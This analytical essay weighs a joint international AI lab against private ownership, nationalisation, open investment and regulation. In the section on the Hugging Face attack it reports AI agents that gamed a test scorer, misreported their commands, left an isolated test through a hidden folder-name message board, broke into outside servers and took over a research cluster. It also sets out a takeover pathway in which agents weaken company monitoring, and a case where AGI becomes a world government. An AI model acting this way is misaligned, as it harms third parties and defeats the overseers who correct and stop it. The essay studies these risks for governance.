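The three historical totals are adjusted for inflation using US consumer prices, so they are only a rough guide to scale. On these figures, the four firms plan to spend almost 500 times CERN's annual budget this year, or about as much as 20 Manhattan Projects or three Apollos. But Apollo's total cost was larger relative to the economy, at about 3 per cent of one year's US output in the mid-1960s, compared with a little over 2 per cent of this year's output for the firms' 2026 plans.

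These figures are not the cost of one AI lab, because the firms' data centres also run search engines, video sites, online shops and other companies' software. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Much of the equipment will also last for years, and Google expects its servers to last six. But capital spending leaves out researchers' pay and electricity bills, and the total does not cover every company that builds data centres for AI.

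Anthropic's accounts are a better guide. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company has since signed deals committing it to $900 billion over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The 12-month bill alone will be about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. But much of that computing will serve customers, which a research lab would not have to do.

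The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates that a European public lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025, *Building CERN for AI*). That is roughly $12 billion to $14 billion a year, which is not far below Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026 but only about a fifth of what Anthropic has committed to for the year ahead. The lab would save money by licensing its models to companies instead of serving users itself. Even so, a budget that looked adequate when the think tank drew it up may no longer be enough to reach the frontier. Governments would also have to keep paying, because AI chips last only about four years.

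### What a state-run lab would need

Chips and power take time to obtain, even with enough money. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and that the company's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. A new public lab would face the same delays unless governments used their legal powers to give it priority.

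Hiring would be harder. Petropoulos and colleagues want a legal form that frees the lab from rigid public pay scales, citing the EU AI Office's difficulty finding a lead scientific adviser. Public salaries are only part of the problem, because staff at the leading companies often own shares, and a public lab would have nothing similar to offer. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day of trading.

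Owning the weights of existing models matters less than it might seem, because a lab willing to start about half a year behind could download an open-weight model for free. To build the next model, it would also need training code, data and people who remember which experiments failed. It would need the legal rights to use all this, including data licences and computing contracts. Anthropic relies heavily on leased computing capacity, so a government that bought the company would acquire mostly leases rather than data centres.

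### Routes from private to public control

The least disruptive option is for governments to contract with AI companies. Defence companies are private, yet the US government controls much of what they do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that the government is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their plants and can block foreign investors. Most of these powers would work on an AI company. The government's influence as a customer would be weaker, because a company with thousands of large customers can turn a government down, which a maker of fighter jets can't afford to do.

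A government could also bring about a merger. Bostrom describes how the United States might waive its competition rules and let one company buy the others, or forbid frontier projects without a licence and grant only one. This would put most of the specialists and chips in one company without public money. It would also create a private monopoly that the government would still have to negotiate with or regulate.

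Buying an existing AI company would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so half of it would cost about $750 billion, roughly three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo program, and the price could rise once the government started buying. The money would go to existing shareholders and would not buy any more chips.

Smaller stakes are more realistic, but they give a government little control. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump said "I might" when later asked about stakes in the two companies. He pointed to Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no seat on the board.

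A crash could make AI companies cheaper for a government to buy. The US government spent about $50 billion rescuing General Motors in 2009 and took about 60 per cent of the company. AI companies could also come to need a rescue. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, and the free cash flow of the four big technology firms has fallen by 70 per cent in a year. But a public lab founded this way would depend on a crash happening, and many of the staff might leave before the government took over.

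The remaining option is compulsion. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies disclose what they can do and put government orders first, but it does not transfer ownership. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise an AI company, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) advocates nationalisation. The Constitution would then require fair compensation, so compulsion would overcome an owner's refusal to sell, but it may not save much money and could not make researchers stay.

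R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all such plans and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That pattern is a reason to examine the case for taking over AI companies carefully, but it does not show that the case is wrong this time.

### How biomedicine divides the work

Biomedical research resembles AI more than the atomic bomb and Moon landing projects did, because private companies develop most new drugs. Governments pay for much of the basic science. The US National Institutes of Health alone spent more than $40 billion a year in the early 2020s. Companies then turn some of the discoveries into products, and regulators decide whether those products can go on sale.

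Governments also steer companies by promising to buy their products. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine, with payment due only if regulators cleared it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Those five governments acted together on a technology that companies owned, without founding a laboratory.

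Governments could do the same for AI by funding safety research, ordering systems that met a strict standard, and keeping others off the market. But vaccine buyers can rely on clinical trials, and nobody has an equally good test of whether a powerful model is safe. Also, a drug does most of its harm after it goes on sale, whereas a developer can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, before selling it. AI rules would therefore have to cover development as well as sale.

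Public funding can also give governments legal rights that they do not use. An American law from 1980 lets agencies license an invention they funded to other companies if its owner fails to make it available. No agency did so in the law's first forty years.

### Bostrom's alternative

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, proposes keeping AI privately owned but spreading the ownership widely. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and investors anywhere can buy shares. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes, but it could still block an unsafe product or halt development. Bostrom calls the present situation an imperfect version of his model.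 He says he has no great conviction that the model is right, but wants it developed so that people can compare it with other options.

Bostrom's case rests largely on time. The companies already have investors, and property law already protects their owners. A body like CERN or Intelsat would need a treaty, public money and a new organisation with no track record. It would also need the support of the people who now run AI companies, who would have more to lose from it. Bostrom thinks regulation written in the usual way could not keep up with an intelligence explosion, so he expects officials might have to work inside a company and make decisions alongside its managers, which they could start without a treaty.

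He also argues that foreigners could trust American property law more than an American treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and foreign partners then have no remedy in American courts. Shareholders, including foreign ones, can sue for compensation if the government takes their property. Britain's exclusion from atomic research in 1946 supports his point about treaties. His point about property law is weaker for the investors who matter most. As Bostrom acknowledges, emergency laws have let the United States freeze or seize foreign-owned assets, and a rival state in a crisis is the most likely target.

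Bostrom's fairness argument uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when very few people have everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and the rest have none of it, the coefficient is

1 − p.

Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a US national project has an inequality score of about 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, which makes open investment slightly less unequal. A joint US-Chinese lab would score lower still, at about 0.8 on the same generous assumption, because the two countries together have about a fifth of the world's people.

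### Whether shares bring control

A share of the profits need not bring a share of the decisions. Bostrom's own illustration has ordinary shares with one vote and founders' shares with 1,000. If founders' shares are a fraction *f* of the total and all the others are ordinary, the founders' portion of the votes is

1000f / (1000f + 1 − f).

If shares carry extra votes, someone with 0.1 per cent of a company's shares can hold half the votes, and someone with 1 per cent can hold 91 per cent. Bostrom would like votes to be spread as widely as ownership, and suggests reserving some shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for AI. But his model doesn't require this, and founders have every reason to keep the votes to themselves. A reader who replied to Bostrom recalls declining an early chance to invest in Anthropic through a vehicle whose manager would have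 held all the votes.

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. The shares on offer were worth only about 5 per cent of the company. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus also included plans for private sales worth $26 billion to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A foreign government could now buy Anthropic shares on the stock exchange and still have no say over what the company trains.

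Bostrom concedes that shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. China would still worry that Washington might restrict its access to the best models, and dividends would not make up for that. He hopes investment would make rivals a little less hurried, and perhaps willing to hold back if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear. Foreign governments would also have a financial reason to prefer a jointly owned body, since most of the tax on an American company's profits goes to the United States.

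A further objection is that shareholders will resist a pause. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published before the sale, cites reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 per cent of its computing commitments. A company with such bills needs new products to sell. Yet Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. So a company with large bills and outside investors can wait for weeks, but it is much more doubtful that it could wait for a year while competitors carried on.

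The government rules that Bostrom's model depends on are also missing, although the investment is in place. On 30 November the heads of several leading labs called for government action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the US government block training runs and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. Exempting small developers would answer much of that complaint, but Congress has not yet acted.

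### The same owners stand in the way of a national programme

Private ownership weakens the case for national programmes and joint labs for mostly the same reasons. Both would need the companies' staff, computing and know-how, and would have to pay for them or take them. An American programme has one large advantage, because Congress can compel American companies and a group of foreign governments cannot. For a joint lab to include those companies, the United States would have to bring them in and then share control with its partners.

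High costs still give smaller countries a reason to pool their money, but the $70 billion Anthropic has committed for the year ahead is only about 1 per cent of US federal spending.

An exclusive lab would have the most trouble with private owners. If governments banned all other frontier training, companies would lose much of the business their investors had paid for while still owing hundreds of billions of dollars on computing contracts. The lab could take over some of those contracts, since it would need the capacity, but shareholders would still demand compensation. A national monopoly would face the same costs.

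Regulation, advance purchases and contracts avoid most of these costs because they leave the companies privately owned. On ownership alone, they are preferable to either kind of public lab. If the United States nationalised its AI companies for some other reason, the founders of a joint lab would no longer have to deal with private owners, but they would have to persuade a single government to share what it had just acquired, as the Baruch Plan tried to do.

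## Loss of control and concentration of power

A frontier model could be as dangerous in a joint lab as in a company. Some advocates of a joint lab think AI poses two dangers that earlier technologies did not. A system might act against the people who built it and harm countries that had no part in the project. Or it might obey its developer so well that the developer gains lasting power over everyone else. Loss of control is a reason to have fewer frontier projects, but concentration of power is mostly a reason to have several.

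### Accidents that cross borders

Countries already suffer from one another's accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Britain restricted the movement of some sheep until 2012 because of the fallout. Laboratory leaks can spread further because germs multiply. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

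States responded to these accidents with rules, not joint facilities. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention requiring governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and in 1994 they adopted another on reactor safety. The risk that a rival's accident could harm everyone therefore does not by itself justify a joint lab.

Unlike a damaged reactor or a virus, an AI system could plan and look for ways around its operators. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so developers might not be able to learn from their mistakes as reactor engineers did.

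The Manhattan Project's one comparable worry was Edward Teller's suggestion in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air. His colleagues used physics they already understood to calculate that this was close to impossible. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation, and Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

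### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious public case of AI agents escaping their developer's control comes from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of those were probably impossible.

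Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. On 8 July some agents began to leave one another messages there by writing them as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

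The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

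### How much control OpenAI lost

The UN's scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The July incident partly fits this description, though OpenAI lost track of its agents for longer than it lost the ability to stop them. OpenAI had blocked an earlier route out of the test environment on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another within days. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, and by 23 July they had locked away the main model's weights.

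The agents did try to hide their cheating. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. To escape its developers' control for long, a system would have had to deceive human reviewers too.

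OpenAI had also switched off many of its normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It estimates that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both findings are reassuring about ordinary use, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it made the monitoring estimate after the breach.

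METR's investigation is more independent but narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 July. They could not run the main model, and they relied on AI agents to read much of the material. Some of those agents were powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

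Cotra, one of the three, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal capacity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judges that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In August she expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually take control of AI development. If governments and armies came to depend on the company's systems, the agents might eventually seize power.

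Cotra's early steps extend behaviour that investigators have now seen, such as recruiting other agents and tampering with records. The later steps depend on the company failing to notice for a long time while it hands over more of its work. No incident has yet tested whether that would happen, and there is no agreed scale for measuring "50 per cent of the way". But Cotra points out that agents that tried harder to fool people might leave no clear warning, so the absence of a worse incident would not be very reassuring.

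Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the models "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributes the incident to a faulty reward function, applied to a task the models had been told to do. OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded cheating supports her explanation. But the attack still hit Hugging Face, and researchers expect badly chosen goals to be one of the main ways people lose control of AI.

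Counts of smaller incidents add little to the evidence on loss of control. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, which a British observatory collected from users' posts on X. Most did no serious harm, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*. In one, an AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place. The total could rise simply because more people use agents and post about them.

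### Evidence that people read in different ways

Experts still disagree about whether the worst danger from AI exists, and the July incident did not settle the matter. Governments argued about who should control the atomic bomb, but after Hiroshima nobody could seriously doubt what it did to a city.

People who accepted the same basic facts about the attack proposed very different remedies. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on extinction from AI. He took the attack as a warning to stop making models smarter, and thought that stopping would probably require global collaboration. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for open work on safety and broad access to AI for defenders. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident to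 governance and notes that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks. Soares's remedy would need a treaty, Delangue's would give more people access to more capable AI, and better governance could start inside OpenAI.

A joint lab is harder to found when governments disagree about the danger, because a government that expects no catastrophe will see little reason to give up its own programme. The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed even though Hiroshima had already shown what the bomb could do. A serious AI accident might create agreement, but if the damage were irreversible, a lab founded in response could come too late.

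National governments can already restrict public access to AI models in some cases. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. But power over releases would not have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Five projects or one

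The simplest argument for a single lab is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. Suppose that five projects each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23 per cent. One equally careful project would have a 5 per cent chance. The numbers are invented, but they show how the number of projects affects the total.

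Much of this gain may not require an international lab. If four of the projects were American and one was Chinese, merging the American ones would leave two projects and a total risk of about 10 per cent. Adding the Chinese project to the merger would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. A joint lab that operated alongside the five would be a sixth project and would increase the risk to about 26 per cent. The argument therefore supports a joint lab only if it replaces other developers.

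The gain also shrinks if the projects tend to fail for the same reason. Let *s* be the chance of a common failure that affects every project, and *q* the chance that a given project fails separately. The chance of at least one disaster among the five is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)⁵.

In the table, each project's total risk stays at 5 per cent, while the share that comes from the common failure varies. The last column shows how many times riskier a single lab could be than each of the five projects before it offered no advantage.

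| Chance of a common failure | Total risk with five projects | Break-even risk of one lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 4.5 times |
| 2.5% | 14% | 2.9 times |
| 4% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 5% | Equal |

If all the risk comes from a flaw that all projects share, five projects are no more dangerous than one. This could happen if every developer used a training method that produced obedient behaviour in tests but failed in more capable systems. A joint lab that used the same method would have the same flaw.

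There is some evidence that AI failures have common causes and so are not independent. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* describes incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI that came to light within weeks of one another. Mistakes or deliberate choices in setting up the tests contributed to several of them. But these incidents cannot show how much of the catastrophic risk comes from common causes.

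Separate projects can also warn one another. The AZB reports that OpenAI's disclosure led other organisations to check their own tests. Such warnings help only if the first failure is small enough to survive and the developer discloses it.

The original calculation could understate the risk from separate projects if they race each other. If racing doubled each project's risk from 5 to 10 per cent, the combined risk from five independent projects would be about 41 per cent. A single lab would avoid that pressure, but it would be safer only if it used the extra time to be careful.

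### Whether a single lab would take more care

A lack of competitors does not guarantee caution. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather could damage their seals. The shuttle was America's only crewed spacecraft, and much of the pressure to launch came from NASA's own schedule. A joint lab would also have deadlines and member governments waiting for results.

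OpenAI's failures in July were also partly organisational. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff connected the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. The people responsible for the response in early July did not understand why the message board mattered. Merging five companies would not by itself get warnings to the right person, and a larger organisation could make that harder.

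Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a careless central project might damage national security more than the present arrangement. She suggests giving technical staff the power to trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts the legal power to block new training runs. Governments could require the same of companies, though pausing would be easier with a single lab.

### The first AGI project as a world government

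If developers solve the problem of control, the danger changes. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, ask what happens when AGI does exactly what its owner wants. Their argument has four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the system will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. A large enough intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
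3. The project can then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless other states stop it in time, the project becomes a world government in practice, even if nobody planned one. It could give power back, but only if it chose to.

They do not claim that this will happen. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. They also list a less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and governments adapt to AGI without much difficulty.

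The type of owner also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely owner to end up ruling, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. This pressure would work less well against a coalition that included most of the chip supply chain and had fewer enemies outside it.

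An international project could therefore be more likely to dominate the world than a national one. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer an international project, because they think a coalition is much less likely to become a dictatorship. They would limit membership to democracies and give outsiders large benefits and guarantees of sovereignty. They warn that without these, excluded states might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. The argument supports a coalition of American allies, but not a joint lab with China.

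Their argument makes an international project more attractive if a world government is a real possibility, but they do not claim that such a project is best overall. For example, a government-led project could increase the risk of an AI takeover if governments are worse than companies at keeping AI under control.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. During those years Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and came close to winning the Chinese civil war, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Stalin also refused to accept the inspectors that Baruch's plan required, despite the American monopoly.

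Part of the reason is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another world war to keep their lead.

This is good evidence that being first with a powerful technology is not enough. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a bomb can only destroy, and having one did not help the United States build the next thousand much faster. The system MacAskill and Hadshar describe could design weapons, run factories and persuade people, and might stop a rival's project without killing anyone. The US government was reluctant to bomb Moscow in 1948, but it might have been willing to disable the Soviet bomb project if it could have done so harmlessly.

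### Whether rivals would have time to respond

The best open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind the frontier. If that gap lasts, the first developer of AGI would have about six months to turn its lead into lasting power before others had similar systems. Factories, power stations and armies take longer than that to build today, and superintelligence would still need materials, machines and experiments. The developer could therefore lose its lead before construction finished.

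Bottlenecks make sudden domination less likely but do not rule it out, for two reasons. First, the gap could widen quickly if the leader used unreleased models to automate its research. Second, some uses of AI need no factories. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face within about three days of reaching the internet, and a leader might be able to sabotage a rival's AI project long before it could build an army.

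Governments could also limit the lead by law. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests outside supervision of how the leader trains and uses its models, and cheap access for others to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. This rule would protect them well if progress were steady, but poorly during an intelligence explosion.

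Selling weights could help protect the world from a dominant developer, but it would also make loss of control and misuse harder to prevent, because more organisations could run and modify dangerous models. The right balance depends on how these risks compare, and nobody has reliable estimates of them.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's analysis compares several Western AGI projects with a single one, assuming that China's projects would continue. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and regulation could have restrained separate companies. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer, by publishing safety research or exposing flaws in one another's models.

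The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China is unclear. Pooling compute could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop when a pause mattered most.

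It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It might be easier to guard, but rivals might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready.

The effect on concentration of power is clearer. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and would probably work more closely with the US president. A small group inside it could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to themselves, because few others could detect it.

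Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but it is very unsure. Its contributors put the chance of catastrophe from AI acting against human intentions below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The analysis predates the Hugging Face attack, which gives more reason to worry about loss of control but doesn't show that a merger would help.

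Forethought's later overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), claims that a US-led international project would significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared with a US-only one. This is consistent with the earlier verdict because the two documents make different comparisons. If both are right, several Western projects and an international project are each better than one national project. Neither comparison shows that an international project is better than several companies under good regulation.

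### Whether governments would check one another

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model to show why several governments might be safer than one. Suppose each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and that *n* leaders would have to agree to do it. If their intentions are independent, the chance is

0.2ⁿ.

With one leader it is 20 per cent, and with four it is 0.16 per cent.

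This reasoning has the same weakness as the five-project calculation because it also treats the risks as independent. If a political movement or a war had a 5 per cent chance of making all four leaders authoritarian at once, the risk of all four becoming authoritarian would be at least 5 per cent. A reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar worried about such a shared cause because people in different democracies often have the same political loyalties.

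The value of *n* also depends on who physically controls the lab. If the United States could seize the data centres and run the model alone, one leader would be enough, whatever the charter required. Voting rules would limit American power only if the partners could enforce them, perhaps by holding parts of the encryption key for the model's weights. Forethought asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful, and the designers of an international project need to answer that too.

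Competing companies and partner governments check an AI developer in different ways. A competitor can build its own model and notice when another developer's claims look wrong. A partner government has legal authority and an army, but may have to rely on the lab's staff to explain what the model can do. If an international lab replaced the companies, governments would supervise it without competitors' independent knowledge to draw on. The partners could also restrain one another while agreeing to exploit everyone outside the coalition.

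Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and the safety tests. It would give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. That would preserve some competition while reducing the number of places that train frontier models from scratch. But OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during reinforcement learning after the initial training. If the companies did that later training, the central project would have to test their versions as well as its own.

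## A joint lab compared with the alternatives

A joint lab would make AI safer only if no single member could take it over and if it changed what other developers did. The published designs differ most on these two points. The alternatives range from stricter rules for companies to a treaty banning anyone from building the most advanced AI.

### Labs that would replace other frontier projects

MAGIC, the exclusive lab with a worldwide moratorium, is the strictest design. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggest two limits on training compute. Runs above the lower limit would need close national oversight, and only MAGIC could carry out runs above the higher one, for which they propose 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which was already on the market, had used about 20 times as much, going by the figure that Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield gives in *Domestic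 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from repeating training runs they had already done, as well as from doing larger ones.

Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban at first, because they already track the size of their customers' training runs. But some of the largest, such as Google, also train frontier models, so they would be policing themselves. Member states would later have to track chips and withhold them from countries that did not comply.

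MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and redesign them until it could prove them safe. It would build stronger models only after that, and would stop if the proof never came. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs. They also point out that if a method for getting the same performance from a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest models more dangerous, so even safety research would need vetting before release.

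Any state could join the moratorium and share the benefits, but few people would see the most advanced research. That is a sensible way to handle the conflict between wide membership and secrecy, though most members would have to trust a lab they cannot see inside. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, but chemical companies had substitutes they could sell. MAGIC would let AI companies keep selling narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, but this would not replace the general models that now bring in their revenue.

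The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a less sweeping rule in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which would sort AI into tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk systems would need a licence. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international lab, and nobody could build extreme-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. This would limit the lab to the systems for which the case for it is strongest. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so regulators would probably have to assign the tiers by compute, which would raise the same difficulties as MAGIC's threshold.

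*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), also written for CIGI, sets out how such a lab might run. It compares the lab with a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project" and bases the lab's governance on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest germs. In their plan, the lab would also identify and respond to global threats from advanced AI. Biosafety laboratories are a good source of rules on containment, access and emergencies, but a poor precedent for countries sharing one lab, because there are dozens of them and most are national.

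### Who would control "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", by William MacAskill, is the most detailed plan for a joint lab led by the United States. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a long enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

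Member states could allow other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and checks to ensure that the model could not automate much AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so much more private work could continue. Only members could buy frontier chips. Non-members that kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude the rest from AI-related trade.

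MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the project's main means of enforcement would depend on factories outside the founding group.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed.

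However, companies' shares carry no votes. If companies own *c* per cent of the project and the count ignores their shares, the American portion of the votes is

52 / (100 − c).

This reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22. If the project sold almost all the available shares to technology companies, the United States could make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's outline prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. His draft treaty, which he calls a work in progress, omits this requirement, perhaps by oversight. Without that requirement, the voting rules might not restrain the United States at all.

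The founders would also have kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The switches would have to work even if the country that controlled the buildings tried to stop them. The founding terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, so the United States would keep its majority throughout the period in which control of AGI might matter most.

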